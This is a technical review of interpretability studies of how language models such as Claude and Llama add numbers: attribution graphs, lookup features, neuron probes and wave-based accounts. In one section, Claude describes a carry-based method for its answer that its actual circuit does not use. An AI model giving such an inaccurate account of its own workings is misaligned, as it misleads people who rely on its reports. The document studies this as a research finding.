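A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore studied Claude through a replacement model, using a network called a cross-layer transcoder that they trained to imitate the output of Claude's MLPs with 30 million features instead of neurons. Like a neuron, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and adds a fixed vector to it, but a feature can also add vectors at several later layers. Training keeps most features at zero, so only about 235 are active on an average token, and many of these each respond to one recognisable thing.

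The imitation has a reconstruction error of about 22%. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms to make up the difference, and they copy the attention patterns from Claude instead of explaining them. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the answer. They show these contributions in an attribution graph, where the nodes are features and the links are their influences. The researchers remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

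Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about Claude. They test a hypothesis by suppressing or activating a group of features in Claude itself and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The Anthropic team also checked what each feature responds to by recording its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. The resulting maps corrected some mistakes. From examples of ordinary text alone, the team had thought that one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

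### Two routes to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes, which start from different properties of the same numbers.

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Register a number to add | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Combine it with the other number | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

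The two descriptions single out one good candidate only when combined. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. For this sum, any estimate from 91 to 99 would give the right answer. The size route can therefore be quite imprecise, and neither route has to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

The size route needs some information about the last digits as well as the tens digits. Both 30 + 55 and 36 + 59 add a number in the thirties to one in the fifties, and both answers end in 5, but the first is 85 and the second is 95. The Anthropic team also found a path of intermediate precision, which may help with such cases.

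Lindsey and colleagues use the name "lookup features" for the features in the middle row of the table, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. There are only 55 pairs of single digits if order doesn't matter. The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 36 + 59, 86 + 19 and every other sum of numbers with those last digits, a total of 200 of the 10,000 sums.

The model needs this middle step because a simple feature just adds a contribution from each number and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose such a feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made from the same four contributions, so they add up to the same amount. At least one of them must therefore also exceed the threshold, although neither sum is 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" can't work directly from the two numbers, but it can work from lookup features that each fire for one pair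 of digits.

This helps answer a question that the bag-of-heuristics account left open: how a neuron can respond to the last digit of a result before the model has produced the result. Claude looks up the last digit from the endings of the two numbers.

### Suppressing one route at a time

If the routes are separate, damage to one should leave the other working. The Anthropic team suppressed the features that register the 6 in 36. This disabled the rest of the last-digit route but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Claude then answered 98 with confidence. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9.

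Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91. By the same logic it should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the team warns against reading too much into the wrong digits. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers weakened the later size features but didn't affect the last-digit route. When the team suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over about five numbers.

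These results are stronger evidence for separate routes than the graph alone, because they come from Claude itself. But they are less extensive than the prompt-by-prompt knockouts in Llama 3.

### The same features in other text

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by $8,970 a month.

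In the clearest case, the model reads an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year, 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36. The attribution graph contains five kinds of feature that also appear in the graphs for plain sums. It has one more group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0, which again separates rough size from last digit.

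When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to the predicted year the same way it does to a sum.

Claude can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. When it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, it uses features for 4 + 5 that by default promote the answer 9. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and together they activate a later part of the circuit that uses the 9 to get 27.

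The lookup features are reused more than one would expect from a loose collection of rules about sums. They behave more like a subroutine, a piece of a program that other parts can call. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how Claude recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

### What Claude says about its method

In a separate test, the researchers asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before, with separate routes for size and last digit.

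The explanation is partly right, since the model combines 6 with 9, but the researchers found no sign that it carries the 1 or adds the tens separately. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but acquired the circuit that does the sums through a different process during training. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds. The graph omits part of the computation, so a carry could still occur elsewhere in the model, but the suppression experiments show that the two routes in the graph affect the answer.

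### How far the graph supports the claim

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also describe their diagrams as highly simplified. The addition diagram leaves out features that the model needs, such as those that detect that the prompt is mathematical or raise the logits of all numbers. They therefore did not measure how much of Claude's performance the diagram explains, so it could be missing an important third route.

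The suppression experiments are also coarse. The team changed whole groups of features at once, pushed them to the negative of their normal values instead of to zero, and chose the range of layers where this had the most effect. Even if a feature has the predicted effect, Claude may produce it through different steps than the replacement model does. The copied attention patterns are probably less of a problem here, since attention in other models mainly brings the two numbers to the last position.

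Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers can only test the finding on other models. The team found a similar structure in an 18-layer model of its own.

### The same kinds of feature in Llama's neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for these features directly in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they calculated an attribution score for each neuron, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to the model's top predictions. They then measured how well a neuron's score separated, for example, the sums that end in 7 from all the others, using the probability that a random sum ending in 7 gets a higher score than a random sum that doesn't. A value of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and 1 or 0 means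 it separates the two groups perfectly.

For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. Many neurons also separated sums by their tens digit, with scores up to 0.965, but their maps were noisier. Arora and colleagues think these neurons may estimate the overall size of the sum rather than its exact tens digit, which would match the size route in Claude.

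They also looked for neurons that track the remainder of the sum after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for 2 and one for 5, which are both divisors of 10. For 3, 7 and 9, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. Nikankin and colleagues' modulo rules include these divisors, but those rules can also describe the two numbers being added or the result of another operation. When Llama adds numbers below 100, single neurons seem to track mainly the remainders that fit decimal notation.

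Automatically generated descriptions of these neurons rarely mention sums. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years such as 2017 in texts on US presidents. Another neuron responds when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president in the 1960s. As in Claude, the components that help with addition also seem to be active when the model writes years.

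The transcoder probably didn't create the distinction between last digit and size, since the same distinction appears in another company's model when no transcoder is used. But for addition, Arora and colleagues rely on attribution scores and don't report what happens when they switch the neurons off. They also looked only for properties of the sum, not for lookup neurons. Llama may not need lookup neurons in the same form, because the argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 assumes that a unit simply adds its inputs. Llama's gated neurons multiply two such totals, so they can avoid that constraint.

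### Neurons or learned features

The study mainly aimed to compare neurons with learned features as the units of a circuit. The test task was grammatical, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Neuron circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a model's activations from a few active units at a time.

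Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse, partly because researchers had used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' own activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Stolfo and colleagues ranked output entries in their study of GPT-J, so their top 400 entries probably exaggerate how widely the arithmetic is spread. The other improvement came from calculating attribution scores more accurately.

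Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the original model, so they have no reconstruction error and researchers don't have to train millions of features first. But a neuron's meaning can be less clear. One neuron in layer 20 of Llama scores above 0.9 both for sums ending in 6 and for sums ending in 7. A learned feature can also represent something that several neurons do together over several layers, which makes the graph shorter but hides how the layers do it.

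Arora and colleagues compared the sizes of neuron circuits and sparse-autoencoder circuits on grammar. That comparison didn't cover arithmetic or the cross-layer transcoder used on Claude, so it doesn't show that neurons are the better unit for addition. Their results do show that a researcher can find the last-digit and size components without learned features, and that a study of learned features should include a proper comparison with neurons.

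### A separate code for each digit

Some researchers divide the answer further, into one part for each decimal place. Levy and Geva (2025) found that language models encode numbers digit by digit, according to Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* (2025). Baeumel and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about calculation in the title of their paper, *Modular Arithmetic: Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit*.

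Showing that a model represents numbers by digits takes different evidence from showing that it calculates by digits. A model could represent 95 as a 9 in the tens place and a 5 in the ones place even if it had calculated the number in some other way. To show that it also calculates by digits, researchers would have to change the components for one place and find that the other digits of the answer stay the same.

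A digit-by-digit calculation also differs from the two routes in Claude. In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to 8, so the components for the tens place need the carry from the ones place to produce the 9 in 95. Claude's size route can instead get the 9 from a rough estimate of the whole sum.

### Stages through the layers

Yan looked for representations of carries and digits in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which answers about 97% of additions of one- to six-digit numbers correctly. He trained linear probes on the last position at every layer and used the logit lens to find the layer at which the right answer became the top prediction. He interprets the results as showing four stages: the model recognises the form of the problem, calculates, represents the digits of the result, and prepares the output.

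| Information | Layers where it becomes available |
|---|---|
| Form of the problem (a + b, b + a or a + a) | Almost 100% by layer 14, even for four-digit numbers |
| Whether each column produces a carry | Rises from about layer 14, almost 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply around layer 16, almost 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
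| The right answer as the top prediction | Layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

The middle of this sequence agrees with the earlier probing and patching results for closely related Llama models. The division between the second and third stages is less convincing. All the sums from 500 to 509 have the same first two digits, so a probe only needs the last digit to tell them apart. It can do this by layer 19, yet the probes for separate digits are not reliably accurate until about layer 28. The delay may reflect how hard it is to find one linear rule for a digit across all three-digit sums, rather than a later step in the calculation.

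The carry results are also ambiguous. Probe accuracy for the carries and for the sum reaches almost 100% at about the same layer, though one would expect the carries to become available first if Llama used them to work out the sum. A carry can also be inferred from the last digits. In 36 + 59 = 95, the answer's last digit, 5, is smaller than the 6 in 36, which only happens when the ones column produces a carry. A model could therefore find the last digit with a lookup and make the carry available to a probe without using it.

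Yan also trained a probe to find the hundreds digit in additions and tested it on other operations. Its accuracy peaked above 80% on multiplication and between 60% and 70% on subtraction, compared with 10% for guessing. As in Gemma, the operations seem to represent results in partly the same way.

### Whether stages conflict with an unordered bag

Yan presents the stages as evidence that Llama calculates answers instead of retrieving memorized ones, but not as evidence that it uses the method taught in schools. The stages are consistent with a bag of heuristics, which allows for some order between earlier and later neurons. A bag of rules spread over many layers would produce a similar sequence, because the right answer can become the top prediction only after enough rules have added to its logit.

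The last-digit route in Claude is harder to explain as a bag of heuristics. Features for "the sum ends in 5" depend on lookup features, which depend on features for the endings of the two numbers. The same steps apply to every sum with those endings, so the route amounts to a small algorithm for the last digit. The last-digit and rough-size routes then each raise the logits of the numbers that fit their result, and the order of these contributions doesn't matter. Claude's addition therefore seems to follow ordered steps within each route, but the routes can be combined in any order.

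The evidence that Llama has a separate route to the last digit is incomplete, because nobody has yet connected the neurons for the last digit of the sum to an earlier lookup step. Researchers could search for neurons that fire for 36 + 59 and 86 + 19 but not for 37 + 58, which has the same answer as 36 + 59 but adds numbers with different last digits. If switching off these neurons changed only the last digit of the answer, and only in sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, Llama would have the same kind of route as Claude.

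## Are the partial rules and the circles two descriptions of one mechanism?

The bag-of-heuristics account and the circular account often describe the same neurons in different terms. Suppose a neuron in Llama 3 fires whenever the result of a sum is even. Nikankin and colleagues would say that it follows a modulo rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it responds to a wave with period 2. Similarly, the activity of a neuron that fires for results from 150 to 180 resembles the crest of a much longer wave. If every rule had such a counterpart, the two accounts would differ only in wording. They make different claims about the model only where they predict different measurements.

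### Translating rules into waves

For remainders, the translation is exact. Let [n is even] equal 1 when n is even and 0 when it is odd. Then

$$[n \text{ is even}] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{2}$$

A rule about the last digit takes more waves:

$$[n \text{ ends in } 2] = \tfrac{1}{10}\left[1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta + 2\cos 3\theta + 2\cos 4\theta + \cos 5\theta\right], \quad \theta = \tfrac{2\pi(n-2)}{10}$$

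If n ends in 2, every cosine is 1 and the total is 1. For any other last digit, the cosine terms add up to −1 and the total is 0. The five waves have periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, and four of these match the most prominent waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL. So a researcher looking for last-digit rules and another looking for waves could both find them in the same layer.

Rules about ranges are harder to translate into waves. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 stays above 0.58 for results from 150 to 180, but also for results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If a neuron responded equally to all three bands, only a third of the subtractions it responds to most strongly would have results between 150 and 180, which is below the 0.6 threshold that Nikankin and colleagues set for that label. A neuron with the label must therefore use more information about size, either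 in its activation or in its value vector. A longer wave or the straight line in the helix could supply this information.

### How adding waves picks out 22

Suppose the right answer is 22 and a model scores each candidate n with four waves that all peak at 22:

$$S(n) = \sum_{T \in \{2,\,5,\,10,\,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(n-22)}{T}$$

The equal weights are only for illustration, since a real model would weight the waves differently.

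| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 12 or 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 or 24 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 21 or 23 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 17 or 27 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The short waves easily rule out 21 and 23, but only the longest wave separates 22 from 12 and 32, and it puts 22 ahead by just 0.19. If these scores were logits, 22 would be only 1.2 times as likely as 12. Llama 3.1 8B also has waves with periods 20 and 50, carried by some of the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found. With these two added, 22 scores 6.00, and the next-highest-scoring numbers below 100 (2, 42, 62 and 82) score 3.50.

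Each wave is a partial rule. The wave with period 2 has the same value at 22 and 48, and the wave with period 100 has nearly the same value at 22 and 23. The order in which the model adds the waves doesn't matter. In both respects, the sum fits the description of a bag of heuristics. But it is also correct for every answer from 0 to 99, because the four cosines all equal 1 only when n − 22 is a multiple of 100. Replacing 22 with a + b gives one formula that covers every sum in that range.

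Adding up many periodic votes can therefore amount to an algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes toy two-layer networks as carrying out a majority-voting algorithm on waves.

However, the formula starts from waves that already peak at the right answer, so it doesn't explain how the model produces those waves from inputs such as 226 and 68, or 18 and 4. The model might multiply sines and cosines, as in the Clock algorithm, or look up pairs of last digits, as Claude seems to do. Both methods could produce the same votes at the end.

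### Rules that do not fit the waves

The rule for identical operands applies to 47 + 47 but not to 46 + 48, although both sums are 94. A mechanism that tracks only the angle of the sum would respond the same way to both. A wave over the difference between the two numbers peaks when the difference is zero, so it could imitate the rule. But a neuron that followed such a wave with period 10 would respond just as strongly to 42 + 52 as to 47 + 47, and would also respond strongly to 47 + 48. No single wave describes a neuron that fires only when the two numbers are equal.

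Digit patterns with an open place are also more specific than a wave. The pattern for 102, 112 and so on up to 192 requires both the right size and the right last digit. Adding a long wave to a wave with period 10 would produce a partial response to 202, which has the right last digit, and to 105, which has the right size. A neuron could build the pattern from these waves, but it would have to multiply them or apply a threshold to their sum to exclude such numbers.

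The neuron for multiples of 13 is also hard to match to the circles. Its rule corresponds to waves whose periods are 13 and fractions of 13, but none of the circles found in language models has a period of 13. However, this neuron works in multiplication, where the helix also fit less well, so the two accounts probably overlap most for addition.

It isn't clear how much of the model's addition depends on these exceptions, the rules that waves can't express, because the figure of 91% of important neurons combines those labeled with any of the five types of rule.

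### Steering the last digit

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3 8B give a particular wrong answer, such as 137 instead of 136 for 120 + 16, which is harder than causing just any error. They used additions with numbers and results from 0 to 999, patched each neuron in layers 16 to 31, and kept the 320 with the largest effects. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while doing the same to 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. This control is fairly weak, since most random neurons probably contribute little to arithmetic.

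Du and colleagues next trained linear classifiers to read the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result from the 320 activations. All were more than 90% accurate, and the researchers used their weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To turn an answer ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

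This produced the intended ones digit in 81.4% of cases, averaged over all pairs of digits, and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. For the hundreds digit, the rate was only 39.0% even with 100 neurons. When the researchers steered the model towards the correct ones digit in sums it had got wrong, they fixed 213 of 388 mistakes.

These results show that the neurons control the digits, but ten separate digit rules could explain that as well as a circle could. The failures are more informative, because separate rules should make all pairs of digits about equally easy to swap. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart and digits that differ by 5 are opposite each other. Steering changes only some of the neurons, so part of the old digit's signal remains. This adds to the signal for a neighbouring digit, because the cosine of 36° is 0.81, but subtracts from the signal for the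 opposite digit, because the cosine of 180° is −1.

The table gives the average success rate that Du and colleagues' results imply for each distance. Distance is counted around the ring, so 9 and 0 are one step apart.

| Steps between old and new digit | Ones digit | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 54.3% |

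For the ones digit, success falls steadily with distance. The pair 9 and 0 is especially useful because the digits are far apart on a line but adjacent on a circle. Changing 9 to 0 worked in 99.4% of cases, and changing 0 to 9 worked in 93.4%. Du and colleagues noticed that distant digits were harder to swap and suggested that the helix might explain this, but did not test the idea.

Another pattern in the tens digit is that steps of 2 and 4 were easier than steps of 1, 3 and 5. A step of 2 changes the number by 20, which is one full cycle of a wave with period 20, so such a wave would support the new answer as much as the old one. This explanation is plausible because Feucht and colleagues found neurons with this period in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody has tested it by removing that wave during steering.

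However, the ones digits don't form a perfect circle. Changing 2 to 7 worked in 83.8% of cases, but changing 9 to 4 worked in only 21.9%, although both pairs are five steps apart. The two other Llama models tested had lower average success rates, 49.4% with 3 billion parameters and 42.3% with 70 billion, and distance had a weaker effect. Ten digit rules could produce the same decline with distance if each also responded to neighbouring digits, with 9 and 0 counted as neighbours, but rules that overlap in this way would be hard to distinguish from a circle.

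### Why 20% and 91% are not comparable

Before training their classifiers, Du and colleagues tried to label the 320 neurons by their strongest activations, with the same threshold of 0.6. They could label only 66, or about 20%. The 91% reported by Nikankin and colleagues measures something different, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Du and colleagues used only 30 categories, one for each digit in each of the three places of the result. They had no categories for the two numbers being added, for ranges, or for remainders other than the last digit, so an important neuron that fires when the first number is even would count as unlabelled. Their sample of neurons and range of numbers also differed from those of Nikankin and colleagues. For rules that directly promote an answer, Nikankin and colleagues ranked sums by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the correct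 answer, while Du and colleagues describe a ranking by activation alone.

A neuron that follows a wave perfectly could also fail to match any single final digit. Suppose a neuron fires equally for all sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Half of these sums end in 2 and half in 7, so the neuron would score 0.5 for each of those digits and get no label. A neuron that fires equally for all even sums would score 0.2 for each even digit. Both neurons would score 1 under the modulo rules in the longer list.

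The classifiers support this explanation because they could identify the digit from all 320 neurons together, although most of the neurons matched no digit individually. For example, a result that is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 2. The 20% figure therefore counts against the idea that most of these neurons each detect one digit, but not against partial rules in general.

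### Waves that a model cannot use

Finding a wave in a model's number vectors doesn't prove that the model can use it. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this in *Convergent Evolution* with a theorem and a comparison of trained networks. They measure a wave by the height of its spike in the Fourier spectrum, which breaks the number vectors down into waves of different periods. They also test whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its vector.

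The theorem shows that if the vectors contain no wave with period T or T divided by a whole number, no linear probe can find the remainder after division by T better than by guessing. It also shows that even an arbitrarily large spike doesn't guarantee that a probe can do so, because the spike measures only how far apart the average vectors for the different remainders are. The vectors for numbers with the same remainder may be scattered so widely around their average that the groups overlap.

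Their proof uses a simple construction. Write each number as n = r + mT, so that for T = 10, r is the last digit and m is the rest of the number. Then place it at

$$e(n) = A r + B m$$

If A is 1 and B is close to 0, all numbers ending in 2 lie close together and a probe can easily find the last digit. If B is also 1, then 12, 21 and 30 all lie at 3, and a probe can't tell their last digits apart. The averages for the ten digits are still one unit apart, so the spike is exactly as high as before. What matters is the largest ratio of variation between groups to variation within groups that any direction v offers:

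$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

S_B describes the variation between the group averages and S_W the variation within the groups.

Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They included a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Both developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. A probe on the transformer's number vectors scored 96 for telling even numbers from odd and 85 for identifying the last digit, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A probe on the LSTM's vectors did no better than guessing on either task, although the LSTM had the larger spike at period 10.

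The spikes can come from how often each number occurs. Fu and colleagues found them in a count of the number tokens in the training text, without any network. They also replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn from the same overall frequencies. A transformer trained on this text still had the spikes, but a probe could no longer find the remainders.

The first two authors, Fu and Zhou, also wrote the 2024 study of waves in GPT-2-XL, and they now list it among those that drew conclusions about modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies to that study's spectra but not to its tests that filtered the waves out. Nanda and colleagues' ablations and Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching are also better evidence than a spike in a spectrum.

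The result also matters for the bag of heuristics, because a neuron that fires only for numbers ending in 8 has to separate them from the rest. On a clean circle with period 10, it can do this with a single threshold, since 8 lies further in one direction than any other digit. If the groups overlap, as they do in the LSTM, a single threshold won't work. The structure that makes a circle useful therefore also lets a simple neuron follow a last-digit rule. A model could use circles as the input to a rule, and the two accounts would then describe consecutive steps.

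### What would make the mechanism an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust, general algorithm. Whether the contrast holds depends on what counts as an algorithm. A strict definition might require ordered steps that are reused for many inputs and that guarantee the right answer by design.

The word "unordered" doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because both require some steps to happen before others. In the circle account, the model must find the angle of a + b before it can score the candidates, just as indirect heuristics must act before the neurons that use them. The contributions can come in any order only in the last stage, where they are added together.

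Both descriptions differ from a table of stored sums because each rule or wave applies to many sums. Naganna and colleagues also tested reuse across formats in Llama models. They took problems that a model solved in one format, such as Python code, but got wrong in another, such as a word problem. They copied the activations of the arithmetic neurons common to all formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activations come from the second half of the model and may already contain the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the formats share a final stage than that they share a way of calculating the sum.

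The guarantee is the hardest requirement to meet. The formula S(n) meets it, because the right answer provably always scores highest among the numbers from 0 to 99. McCracken and colleagues' approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for toy networks. A bag of heuristics meets the requirement only if, for every sum and every wrong answer, the rules that favour the right answer outweigh those that favour the wrong one. Separately learned rules could satisfy this condition, but no general principle ensures that they do, so someone would have to check every case.

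A model can meet this requirement and still make mistakes. A pocket calculator with a loose connection, for example, still contains a correct procedure for addition. Llama would sometimes be wrong if it ran a correct procedure with noise, but also if its rules had gaps. It meets the requirement if its design would give the right answer without the noise.

### A test case with lengths and weights

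A study of another numerical task shows how closely heuristics and exact procedures can resemble each other. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One can answer by adding two differences on a logarithmic scale, one between the numbers r and the other between the sizes s of the units:

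$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

Here the difference between the numbers is 1.96 and the difference between the units is −2, so M is −0.04 and the second length is larger. The models were accurate when M was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a rule based on simple cues that gives a wrong answer for at least one input, and heuristic aggregation as a weighted sum of such cues. By this definition, comparing only the numbers and comparing only the units are both heuristics. But adding the two differences with equal weights gives M, which is always correct. The definitions therefore allow an aggregation of heuristics to be exact, just as a sum of individually unreliable waves can be.

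To find out which cues the models use, the researchers fitted simple linear formulas to each model's preference between the two answers. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the table gives the share of the variation in preference that each formula explained on new comparisons of metric lengths.

| Information in the formula | All comparisons | M close to zero |
|---|---|---|
| M itself | 69% | 2% |
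| Both lengths converted to one unit | 69% | 4% |
| Exact differences in number and unit | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

Near the boundary, the crude formula did far better than the exact ones. The model's preferences there depend heavily on which side has the larger number or unit, even when this leads to the wrong answer. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped the number and unit differences inside the model, its answers changed in the predicted direction more reliably than when they swapped the two converted quantities.

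They caution that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism the model uses. The formulas are also linear, so they could miss a more complicated procedure. Still, exact conversion and crude cues led to different predictions on some of the study's comparisons, and there the crude cues predicted the model's behaviour much better. Research on addition needs similar cases.

### Differences that researchers could test

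A neuron for even results can be called a heuristic or a wave, and the choice is only a matter of wording because the two formulas are identical. Whether to call a sum of votes an algorithm is also a matter of wording, once everyone agrees on how the votes arise and when they fail. Other differences between the two descriptions are about the model and can be tested.

A neuron's response should change sharply if it follows a rule and gradually if it follows a wave. For example, a neuron that strictly follows the range rule should fire equally at 151 and 165, but one that follows a wave centred on 165 should fire less at 151. Researchers could test this by replacing the same neurons' activations first with the best-fitting rules and then with the best-fitting waves, using the same number of adjustable values for both. In language models, researchers have so far made a similar replacement only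 with waves, in GPT-J.

Researchers could also test whether the model has one circle or ten separate rules by fitting a circle to the activations for the digits 0 to 7 and using it to predict how to steer the model towards 8 and 9. The first eight digits determine where the other two should be if all ten lie on a circle, but provide little information about them if each digit has its own rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a similar test on the number tokens, but nobody has run one on the neurons that write the answer.

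A third test would measure how much of the model's accuracy depends on something other than the waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) offers a template. In small networks that learned modular arithmetic, it compares keeping only five waves in the MLP's activations with removing only those five. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points. Researchers could apply the same test to the neurons labelled with rules in Llama. If keeping only the decimal waves preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, the rules for identical operands and for digit patterns would be minor exceptions. If accuracy fell sharply, the circular account would be missing something that accuracy depends on.

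The result could also show whether the model's design is correct but noisy. In Nanda and colleagues' toy network, the part outside the key waves was mostly noise. In GPT-J, using only the fitted waves lost about a quarter of the performance. Either the departures from those waves help GPT-J add, or its neurons use waves that the formula left out. Adding more periods to the formula would help distinguish these explanations. If the lost performance returned, the missing part would be circular too.

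## Which account predicts the errors on short sums?

A model's mistakes can help decide between accounts of how it adds if the accounts predict different mistakes. The table lists the predictions of each account and of the simpler idea that the model has memorised sums. An asterisk marks a prediction that at least one rival shares.

| Account | Which sums fail | How far off the answers are | What damage to chosen neurons does |
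|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rules | Sums whose matching rules are missing or too weak | Wrong answers fit most of the same rules, so they are often off by exactly 10* | Sums that fit the damaged rule suffer most |
| Circles | Sums whose angles are imprecise, and large sums if the long waves are weak* | Off by a whole period, most often 10* | Removing a wave lets in the wrong answers that only this wave ruled out |
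| Separate routes | Sums whose size estimate is off by more than about 5, which may be the larger ones* | Off by exactly 10 if the size is wrong*, or the right size with a wrong last digit | One part of the answer goes wrong and the other stays right |
| Memorised sums | Sums that are rare in the training text, including many with large numbers* | The answer to a similar sum, at no fixed distance | A few particular sums suffer |

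Errors of exactly 10 show why the asterisks matter. Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 with 85 instead of 95. A rule for the tens digit may have been too weak, as in the voting example with 158 and 168. But 85 and 95 also have the same angle on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If the model finds the rough size and the last digit by separate routes, a size estimate of 89 would make 85 the nearest number that ends in 5. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. Even a model with a store of sums might retrieve 36 + 49 by mistake, though it should then retrieve 36 + 58 about as often and answer 94. If a large share of errors were exactly 10, that would therefore count somewhat against memorisation, but it wouldn't help us choose between the other accounts.

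Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all make more mistakes when the two numbers being added are large. Every account can explain this in some way, so it doesn't help to choose between them either.

Which sums fail also depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of additions right when Kantamneni and Tegmark introduced each one as a correct addition problem. On nearly the same additions without an introduction, Feucht and colleagues measured 97.2% in one experiment and 94.6% in another. A drop from 98.0% to 94.6% means about 540 mistakes in 10,000 sums instead of 200, so the model can add many of the sums it gets wrong.

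### More matching rules, but the wrong answer

Nikankin and colleagues tested their own account on 50 problems that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. They considered two explanations for the failures: the bag might contain too few rules for some problems, or it might contain enough rules but they work badly. In the second case, a neuron might fail to fire for a problem that fits its rule, or its value vector might add too little to the logit of the right answer.

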